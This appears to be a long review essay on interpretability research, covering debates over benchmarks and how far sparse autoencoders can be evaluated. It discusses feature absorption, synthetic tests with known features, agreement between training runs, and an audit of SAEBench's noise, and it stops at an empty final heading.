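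According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise. He sees this as good for measurement because the field has plenty of room to improve before it exhausts its metrics. For now, researchers have to use weaker tests, and they make progress by getting comparable results under stronger ones. He admits that this creates a bad incentive, because a paper that explains the same simple behaviour as an older paper, but under a harder test, appears to achieve nothing new. He proposes changing what the field rewards.

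Gao compares two circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in a certain kind of sentence. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and it left the MLPs unexplained. Gao's team has since found circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity that contain about half a dozen channels and neurons. His team's test was also slightly harder. When the 2022 team removed the rest of the network, they replaced each part's activation with its average over similar sentences, which preserves whatever those sentences have in common. Gao's team used the average over the model's whole range of training text, which removes that shared information too.

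These numbers are not fully comparable, because the newer circuits come from models the team trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges this, and also that randomly chosen neurons in the new models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. He guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models. He hopes that an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, would teach researchers enough to attempt GPT-2, then successively larger models.

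The sharpest reply came from a commenter who asked what "full understanding" could mean. It can't mean that one person can answer any question about a model, because the model has absorbed more detail about the world than a person can hold. Giving the person unlimited time for each question doesn't help much, because to be certain of an answer they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which brings all the detail back. They could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. Even these are difficult to get, because some components compensate when researchers remove another one (an effect called self-repair), and some attention heads push against the answer the model eventually gives. The commenter added that a person who settles for such answers is no longer doing anything very different from the pragmatists.

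This is a good argument against a complete explanation, and Gao says that full understanding might be impossible. It is a weaker argument against his proposal for measuring progress, which only requires that some explanations pass stricter tests than others. The commenter liked most of the research that Gao wanted to see and thought it especially likely to apply to very different future systems. Their disagreement was mostly about whether it makes sense to aim for an unreachable goal.

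Gao's ladder of tests puts him closer to the advocates of benchmarks than to some of his allies. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic, in their 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend work that produces no score. They argue that researchers are still working out the goals of interpretability and need room to explore without benchmarks, fixed metrics or settled conventions about what counts as a result. The usual term for such a field is "pre-paradigmatic", after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" for the shared problems and methods of a mature science.

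Their strongest argument is that choosing a metric means assuming a theory. Scoring SAEs by reconstruction at a given sparsity assumes that the best description of an activation is the shortest accurate one. The Matryoshka work later attributed some faults of SAEs, such as feature absorption, to this preference for short descriptions. If the field had made the reconstruction-sparsity curve its official benchmark in 2023, the Matryoshka design, which addressed those faults, would have scored lower than earlier ones.

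Potts sympathises with Olah and Jermyn but has seen what can happen to a field that stays at this stage. In 1995 the linguist Noam Chomsky published *The Minimalist Program*, and he has always insisted that it is a program and not yet a theory. More than 30 years later, after intense study by many linguists, it is still a program, which has become a running joke among them. Researchers who never have to say what would count as failure are never obliged to stop. Kuhn's own account also gives Olah and Jermyn less support than they might like, since he thought that a paradigm wins its status by doing better than its competitors at solving a few problems that people in the field consider urgent. On this account, a field leaves the exploratory stage partly by agreeing on some problems.

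One example from linguistics can't establish how long exploration should last in interpretability, which is a much younger field. The DeepMind team's experience is better evidence because the team had good reason to want SAEs to succeed. They explored for months, solved several technical problems, found new designs, and still couldn't tell whether the approach was working. This is evidence against exploring with no check at the end, but it doesn't show whether the check should come after two weeks or two years. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey's group at Anthropic follows its curiosity until it works out what is going on, and finds objective tasks helpful for confirming a result at the end but not for guiding the work. They also consider the group unusually successful at this kind of exploration.

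### Questions that evidence can answer

This dispute is partly about patience and how soon dangerous AI will arrive, and experiments on SAEs will not settle that part. But the people involved also make factual claims that can be checked.

The simplest question is whether an SAE that reconstructs better at the same sparsity also has latents that correspond better to what the model represents. If so, the 2024 competition between SAE designs was more useful than the DeepMind team now thinks, and researchers can guide their work with an automatic score that is easy to compute. If not, they spent a year and a half improving a score that doesn't track how well the latents match what the model represents.

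At a minimum, richer benchmarks have to give the same method about the same score each time. Two SAEs of identical design will differ if their training starts from different random numbers. When their scores differ by as much as the scores of two different designs, a ranking of the designs depends partly on chance, and Furman's worry about what the score means hardly matters.

A good score for a circuit may not show that researchers have found the mechanism the network uses. MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, measures progress only if good scores show this at least roughly. Gao's plan also depends on this, because it assumes that each stricter test brings the surviving explanations closer to the truth. Researchers can check directly whether a circuit is correct in networks with known algorithms, within the limits that Furman describes.

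Pragmatists care most about whether a tool that looks inside the model does a practical job better than prompting, a simple probe, or reading what the model wrote. If such tools generally failed this test, that would not refute the case for understanding, because understanding is expected to help most where behaviour can't distinguish between two explanations. But its defenders should then be able to name tasks of that kind where looking inside the model gave a better result.

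The claim that takes longest to test is that understanding outlives the methods and models that produced it. Much of Gao's case depends on this claim. Nanda and colleagues doubt that much of classic mechanistic interpretability will transfer to a new kind of AI, though they name superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across different kinds of network. Ten months later, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition.

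## Whether better reconstruction means better features

The SAE designs of 2024 competed on the assumption that better reconstruction at the same sparsity means better features. This assumption fails in at least one simple case, where a dictionary of wrong directions reconstructs exactly as well as the right one and has a lower training loss. This happens even though only a few latents are active at once, which should make it hard for wrong directions to reconstruct anything.

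### Feature absorption

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as perpendicular unit vectors a and b. The word "snake" has both properties, so its activation is a + b. A correct dictionary has one latent for a and another for b. Both are active at strength 1 on this word, so the reconstruction is perfect and the L1 penalty is 2.

If we now replace the latent for b with one that points along a + b, the new latent reconstructs the activation for "snake" perfectly by itself. It is active at strength 1.41, because a + b has length √2 and dictionary directions must have length one. The L1 penalty therefore drops from 2 to 1.41, and the number of active latents drops from two to one. Nothing changes for other words that start with S, so the wrong dictionary has the lower loss for any λ above zero. But the "starts with S" latent no longer activates on "snake", and someone who reads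 a sample of the words that activate it will probably never notice the exception.

This works only because "snake" never occurs without its first letter. If b could appear alone, reconstructing it with the wrong dictionary would require 1.41 of the combined latent minus 1 of the "starts with S" latent, which is impossible because latent activations can't be negative. So absorption needs hierarchical features, where one implies the other, and language has many of these.

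Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the fault and began by producing it on purpose. They made artificial activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one rare feature occur only alongside the most common one. The common feature's latent stopped responding whenever the rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features.

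Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent picked out tokens that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's positive results that are correct with the share of real cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.) But it did not activate on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active. The "short" latent's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

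All of the hundreds of SAEs tested showed absorption, and wider and sparser dictionaries showed more of it. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly activates in its place.

Dropping the L1 penalty isn't enough to solve the problem in the later designs. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both L1 and TopK favour absorption when reconstruction is equal. Under L1, the penalty falls at every step from 2 to about 1.41, so gradual training moves towards absorption. When the "snake" latent has taken over half of *a*, for example, the penalty is 0.5 + √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.62. TopK doesn't penalise strength, but complete absorption frees one of the k places, and the SAE can use that place to rebuild another part of the activation, which can raise the reconstruction score.

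To reduce absorption, Jin and colleagues add a penalty computed over many inputs together. Take ten words that start with S, one of which is "snake", and ignore the features specific to the other nine. The ordinary L1 penalty is 11 for the correct dictionary and 10.41 for the wrong one. The new penalty squares each latent's activations, adds them up over the ten words and takes the square root. It is √10 + 1, or 4.16, for the correct dictionary and √9 + 1.41, or 4.41, for the wrong one, so it favors the correct one. They apply it only to pairs of latents with similar directions, since otherwise it would merge unrelated features. Adding it to BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B reduced absorption without changing reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs still had less absorption, but reconstructed somewhat less accurately. The guarantee depends on a condition that held in 88 percent of the absorption cases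 they checked. Even if the guarantee is incomplete, the experiment shows that two SAEs can have the same reconstruction score and clearly different amounts of absorption.

In the "snake" example, the data contain enough information to find the right dictionary, because many other words start with S. But *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

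### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check an SAE's dictionary against known answers by making up activations from features they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, with random strengths. They gave the SAEs favorable settings, including 3,200 latents to match the number of true features and a target L0 of 20. Then they compared each true feature with its nearest latent by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

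When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for just 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. But TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

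One could object that 71 percent is low. The same team's SAEs explained 85 percent on Gemma 2 2B, and packing 32 times as many features as dimensions into such a small space causes a lot of interference. The team's features also occurred independently of each other, unlike real features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. To make an activation, its program draws a random number for each feature, with slight correlations between the numbers. A feature is present if its number is above a threshold, which is set to give the feature its intended frequency, from 40 percent of activations for the most common feature to 0.05 percent for the rarest. Two thirds of the features belong to trees. A child such as "golden retriever" can be present only if its parent "dog" is, and only one child of the same parent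 can be present at a time. The program removes features that break these rules, then draws a strength for each remaining feature and scales each child's strength by its parent's. Finally, it multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. On average, 34 features are present in an activation.

The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume this is always true of SAEs on language models. They measured how well the latents' directions matched true features, and how well each latent detected its best-matching feature. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both measures, with an average F1 for detection of up to about 0.88, even though their reconstruction was poor. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but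 scored badly on both measures. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly throughout.

Even 0.88 leaves room for improvement. Probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was available. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that SAEs also perform worse than probes on real models, as Kantamneni and colleagues had found.

The benchmark also lets Chanin and Garriga-Alonso change one property of the data at a time. When they reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, explained variance fell for every design except matching pursuit. For matching pursuit it rose, while the latents matched the true features less and less. They conclude that the method was fitting the accidental overlaps. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect on most designs, raising explained variance and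 slightly lowering F1. Earlier work had shown that SAEs can improve reconstruction by using one latent for a mix of features that often occur together.

These results depend on how well the artificial data resemble a real model's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they had to guess the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the amount of superposition, and that they assume every feature is a single direction. The trees also favour Matryoshka SAEs somewhat, because that design was built for general features with special cases.

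Korznikov and colleagues also ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, and the results give a further reason for caution. The table compares the results for 20 active latents with those from their own test, which used unequal frequencies. The last column gives the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent.

| Design | Explained variance, own test | Features recovered, own test | Explained variance, SynthSAEBench | Similarity to true features, SynthSAEBench |
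|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.71 | 43% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.71 | 7–9% | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.71 | 7–9% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Korznikov and colleagues take this as confirmation, because three designs have high explained variance but low similarity. However, the designs with better reconstruction on SynthSAEBench also had better features, in exactly the same order. Matryoshka came last in this test, but first when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the same benchmark. This may be because Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own small test, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned the training to the benchmark and changed the part of the Matryoshka loss that deals with dead latents. The two teams also measured similarity slightly differently. The synthetic tests give much stronger evidence that a design can reconstruct well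 without learning good features than they do about which design to use.

A reconstruction score depends on the encoder as well as the dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations made from about 3,000 features. The TopK and original ReLU designs both learned dictionaries with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true features, but because their encoders differed, TopK explained 81 percent of the variance and ReLU only 66 percent.

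Choi and colleagues then kept the TopK dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder's quick estimate with a slower calculation of the best latent strengths for each activation. Explained variance rose from 0.81 to 0.92, and the correlation between the latents' strengths and the true ones rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With about 12,000 features, TopK's dictionary was mostly wrong. The slower calculation still raised explained variance from 0.40 to 0.42, but the correlation stayed at 0.02. So better reconstruction meant more accurate latents only when the dictionary was already right, and nobody knows whether it is right on a real model.

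### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations with either the encoder or the decoder wholly or partly fixed at random values, and checked whether these SAEs scored worse on the usual metrics. In the "frozen decoder" version, the dictionary directions stay fixed at random values and only the encoder learns. In the "frozen encoder" version, the directions that determine which inputs activate a latent stay fixed at random values, while the thresholds and the dictionary learn. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

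The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active on average, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy from using only the latent that best separates a concept, such as a language or a sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. The causal editing test measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing one fact and at leaving the others alone.

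| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had one language model describe what activates each latent and another predict the latent's activity from that description. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

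The paper's abstract concludes that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 versus 0.72 for probing and 0.73 versus 0.72 for causal editing. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The one that nearly matched the trained SAE in probing did much worse in editing, and no partly random SAE did as well as the trained one on every measure.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can align much more closely with a real feature than a random direction would, though not perfectly. In the frozen decoder version, the encoder can still learn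 what each latent responds to. Probing uses only the encoder's output, so a good probing score may reflect real learning.

Still, the result casts doubt on the usual scores. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a lean of only 0.31, probing still scored at least 0.64 and causal editing at least 0.68. The frozen encoder, which is the cleanest test for probing, stayed well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of random latents, some will happen to follow almost any concept. Causal editing has a different problem in a later layer of Gemma, where every version, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as the 0.5 that an edit that changed nothing would score.

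They also found that a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 percent of its training steps, while most of its dictionary directions were still close to their random starting points. By the end of training, it had reached 0.86. An SAE can apparently get most of its reconstruction score by learning how to combine the directions it started with. If so, SAEs that start from different random directions should end up with different dictionaries.

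### Whether separate training runs agree

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. Because an SAE's latents have no natural order, they matched each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both gave the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of latents were shared. For SAEs with 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 percent were.

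Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a given run still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to letter fragments inside longer words. On average, though, shared latents were more interpretable.

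Three standard ways to improve reconstruction reduced the overlap between SAEs, which complicates the case for the 2024 designs. TopK SAEs agreed with each other less than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty did, even at the same sparsity. Agreement also fell with larger dictionaries and with more active latents. Longer training was the exception, since it increased agreement.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the effects of training data on reconstruction and on features by comparing SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The gap in recovered loss was modest at 5 million tokens and had nearly disappeared at 25 million. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of features closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, rising to 29 percent at 50 million. Anyone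 relying on the reconstruction score would have stopped training long before the features stopped changing. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such SAEs will converge on the same features as the data grow, provided several conditions hold, including that a single best dictionary exists and that training finds it.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not the list of features "truly used" by the model. They don't conclude that latents found in only one run are artefacts, though that is one possible explanation. Another is that each run finds a different part of a list of true features that is longer than either dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues describe a third possibility from work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall into small groups that recur between runs.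 On this account, each run finds the same group but describes it with different directions.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should treat agreement between runs as a goal. Their measure pairs up the latents of two SAEs and averages the similarity of the pairs. With suitable design choices, they reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model, and they found that latents which agreed more also had explanations closer in meaning. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent, because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches, and Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test that also involved the encoder. Both figures also depend on the model and dictionary size.

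Agreement between runs would be a useful substitute for the missing list of true features if it rose and fell with correctness. Choi and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with 16 combinations of dictionary size and feature frequency. The similarity between two runs' dictionaries had a correlation of 0.90 with their similarity to the true features, and the corresponding correlation for the strengths of the latents was 0.99. Both correlations are high, but they pool easy settings, in which most methods agree and are right, with hard ones, in which most methods neither agree nor are right. They are therefore weaker evidence that agreement can identify the better of two SAEs on the same model.

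ConSDL, the method Choi and colleagues propose, has no encoder. For every activation, it solves for the best strengths of the dictionary's latents, then updates the dictionary. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. On four small vision and language models, its dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, about 18 percent above the average of the older designs but only about 2 percent above the best of them. Its reconstruction was about the same as that of the older designs, so a dictionary can be more reproducible without reconstructing better. Probing results were also about the same, so single latents were not noticeably better at picking out concepts.

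Agreement between runs can mislead if it replaces reconstruction as the measure of a dictionary's quality. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues removed the two additions they use to stabilise training. Similarity between runs on the vision model CLIP was then 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the full version, but three quarters of the entries in that version's dictionary were unusable, nearly all because they duplicated other entries. Absorption can also lead runs to agree on a wrong dictionary, because the loss favours the same one in every run. Separate runs may well all give the "starts with S" latent the same exceptions.

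### What reconstruction still measures

*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the reconstruction term in the loss keeps the encoder from producing sparse labels that have little to do with the model. A low reconstruction score is informative because whatever the SAE leaves out can't appear in any explanation built from its latents. Reconstruction also distinguished the partly random SAEs from trained ones most reliably. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 statistical comparisons between trained and partly random versions. Explained variance was significantly higher for the trained SAE in all 30, probing accuracy in 21 and causal editing in 20. They had only three runs of each version, so the test may have been too weak to detect real differences in the remaining cases.

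A high score doesn't establish that the activations contain anything worth finding. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs on the outputs of two image models, BiomedParse (for biomedical images) and DINOv3 (for general images), for about 910,000 CT and MRI images. As a control, they used an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They tested how well the SAEs' latents could classify the anatomy in an image, measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

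Across 32 SAE settings, explained variance ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 for BiomedParse and from 0.59 to 0.92 for the untrained copy, so the best SAEs on random weights reconstructed about as well as those on the real model. But the untrained copy's SAEs scored only 0.61 to 0.65 in classification, while the best SAEs for BiomedParse and DINOv3 reached about 0.82 and 0.85. DINOv3 scored higher than BiomedParse even though its SAEs reconstructed worse, with an explained variance of 0.65 to 0.84.

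This is good evidence that a practical test can distinguish cases that reconstruction can't, but weaker evidence about SAEs. Wesp and colleagues don't give a classification score for the untrained model's outputs without an SAE, so the SAEs may have faithfully reconstructed activations that contained little useful information. They also changed the model and kept the SAE design, whereas someone choosing between JumpReLU and BatchTopK keeps the model and changes the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues did vary the SAE, and the gaps in their practical tests were much smaller. Differences between two competent designs are likely to be smaller still, and Chanin's audit of SAEBench examines whether the benchmarks can detect them.

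The 2024 contests were probably worthwhile, if SynthSAEBench is a fair guide. In a version of the benchmark with deeper trees, the original L1 design was poor at both reconstruction and finding features, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK were better at both. The two measures diverged only for Matryoshka and matching pursuit. An improvement in reconstruction is now too ambiguous to publish by itself, since it can come from a better dictionary, a better encoder, absorption or a good fit to interference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, advises researchers to report dead latents, duplicates and agreement between runs alongside reconstruction, and to use ablation and steering to check that a latent has the effect its label implies.

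## Whether the benchmarks can rank sparse autoencoders

Two SAEs can reconstruct equally well and still differ in their features, so researchers also compare them on what their latents do. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard collection of such tests. It scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight tests. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight at the usual levels of sparsity, despite slightly worse reconstruction.

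In May 2026, Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, published an audit of it. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of the tests and that most of the others don't reliably distinguish SAEs of similar design.

### How the tests work

Three of the eight tests measure recovered loss, feature absorption and unlearning. Unlearning means making a model forget dangerous biology while it still answers questions on other subjects. Chanin audited the other five tests and a later version of one of them.

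Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can pick out a human-labelled concept, such as the language of a text. The program averages each latent's activity over a text and finds the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept. It then trains a probe on only those k latents. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts, averaged over 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. Karvonen and colleagues mainly report the result for k = 1. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets from a probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues and chooses the probe's settings by trying several on held-out data.

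Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts in separate latents. Researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but show it only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They ablate the latents most closely tied to gender, then test the classifier on male and female members of both professions. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

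SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a fairly trained classifier − accuracy before)

Suppose the biased classifier is right 65 percent of the time and one trained without the bias is right 95 percent of the time. If ablation raises the biased classifier to 74 percent, it closes 9 points of the 30-point gap, so the score is 0.3.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. Researchers train one probe for each of several professions, ablate the latents that matter most to one probe, and measure how much the accuracy of every probe falls. The score is the targeted probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the others. If ablating the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 12 percentage points and that of the other probes by 2 points on average, the score is 0.10. SCR and TPP scores both depend on how many latents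 the researchers ablate. SAEBench reports results for up to 500, but Karvonen and colleagues focus on 20, which is few enough for a person to inspect. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting.

In the automated interpretation test, one language model describes a latent, and a second, the judge, uses the description to predict which passages activate it. The judge gets 14 new passages, 4 that activate the latent and 10 chosen at random, and the score is its accuracy averaged over 1,000 latents. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right on about 10 of the 14, or 0.71, so a score of 0.84 is only about 0.13 better than ignoring the description.

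RAVEL is the causal editing test in which researchers try to make a model answer that Paris is in Japan. The program computes the latents for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and learns which of Tokyo's values to copy into those for Paris. The main score averages a cause score, for changing the country, and an isolation score, for not changing the language spoken in Paris.

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the tests into one overall score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. They also found that many scores change with sparsity alone. SAEs with few active latents tend to score better on automated interpretation, while SAEs with more than 400 active latents, far above the usual range of 20 to 200, score better on TPP and RAVEL. They therefore advise researchers to train each design at several levels of sparsity and compare the whole series, which also guards against lucky results.

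### Scoring the same SAE five times

A useful benchmark has to be reliable, meaning that it gives the same SAE about the same score each time, and valid, meaning that the score rises and falls with the quality researchers want to measure. Scoring SAEs by the alphabetical order of their file names, for example, would be reliable but not valid.

Karvonen and colleagues required their tests to be reproducible, so repeating a test with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) should give the same score. But the seed is arbitrary, and it affects things like which latents the judge assesses. Chanin therefore ran each test with five different seeds on the same SAE, so any spread in the scores must come from the test. The SAE, from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection, was a JumpReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

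| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
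| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP with 50 latents had a standard deviation equal to 23 percent of its average. With 10 latents it was 39 percent.

The last column gives the gap that two SAEs must show before anyone can say which scored higher, if each has had one run. Chanin calculates it from the standard deviation s:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The 2.78 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. It would be 1.96 if s were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

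Suppose one SAE scores 0.722 on one-latent sparse probing and a new design scores 0.745. Since s is 0.009, the smallest reliable difference is 0.035, and these scores differ by only 0.023. The new design may well be better, but this result can't establish that.

More runs help. If the researchers test each SAE with three seeds and compare the averages, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 2.27 s, or 0.020, and the same gap of 0.023 would be enough. With five seeds each, it falls to about 1.46 s, or 0.013. (Chanin's text gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s for these two cases, which doesn't match his formula.)

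The thresholds also depend on the SAE. Chanin repeated the measurements on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B. The ranking of the tests by noise was broadly similar, but the amount of noise differed. On the smaller Gemma Scope SAE, the standard deviation for one-latent sparse probing was 0.004, which lowers the threshold to 0.016, so a gap of 0.023 would count there after a single run. Chanin says the standard deviations vary by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, but his tables contain larger differences. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.060 on GPT-2 Small and 0.007 on Llama. He recommends treating the published thresholds as a rule of thumb and recalculating them when a close result matters.

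RAVEL's main score is reliable across runs, but the cause and isolation scores it averages are not. The main score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, compared with 0.019 for cause and 0.018 for isolation. This can happen only if the cause and isolation scores move in opposite directions, so the runs that changed the target fact more often must also have disturbed other facts more often.

### Scores during training

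Researchers can use the smallest reliable difference to tell whether one particular SAE scored higher than another, but not whether one design is better, because training the same design again gives a different SAE. Chanin studied this with two groups of SAEs, which he tested repeatedly as they trained on Gemma 2 2B.

The first group had four clearly different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents. He trained them on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at 28 points along the way. Scores for probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's main measure rose during training. TPP and SCR scores with 500 latents ablated fell, as if training had made the SAEs worse. TPP rose for all four SAEs with 10 or fewer latents ablated, but fell for all four with 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 latents ablated. The steeper of these declines was about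 0.09 over the run, roughly three times the smallest reliable difference.

The results at 500 latents are arguably a poor basis for criticism, since Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that patterns broke down there. The decline of SCR at 10 latents is harder to dismiss. The test also assumes that training always improves an SAE. Training probably does so overall, but the training loss also favours absorption, so a score that is sensitive to absorption could correctly fall as training proceeds. Testing the scores on SAEs of known quality is a better way to check for this.

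The second group was closer to what researchers compare in practice. Its four Matryoshka designs differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes they used at each training step, from one to four. Chanin trained each design three times with different seeds, on 300 million tokens. He then split the variation in every score into parts due to the design, the training seed, and fluctuation between checkpoints.

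Only 7 of the 34 scores he examined could be used to distinguish the designs, meaning that design accounted for more than a fifth of the variation. In simulations with pure noise, this happened less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven are basic measurements: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original, and the share of latents that are alive. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's main score. For one-latent sparse probing in its original form, design accounted for 5 percent of the variation and the training seed for 71 percent, so a researcher who trained each version once would mostly be comparing the effects of different seeds.

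For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR with 10 latents, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks by itself. Chanin's calculation of the chance level implies that choosing winners at random among four designs would give three different ones 38 percent of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores.

The result shows that these 27 scores give little help with the small design choices that papers often report, but it doesn't prove that the scores are bad. The four designs may have features of nearly equal quality, in which case even a good test might not separate them. Their reconstruction differed consistently, but reconstruction is an unreliable guide to feature quality.

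Chanin also checked whether the tests agreed with each other, using rank correlation, which is +1 when two tests put SAEs in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between pairs of scores was +0.44 for the four very different SAEs and +0.08 for the four similar ones. Some disagreement is desirable, because Karvonen and colleagues chose the tests to measure different things. But sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents should agree, and their correlation among the similar SAEs was −0.4.

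### SAEs of known quality

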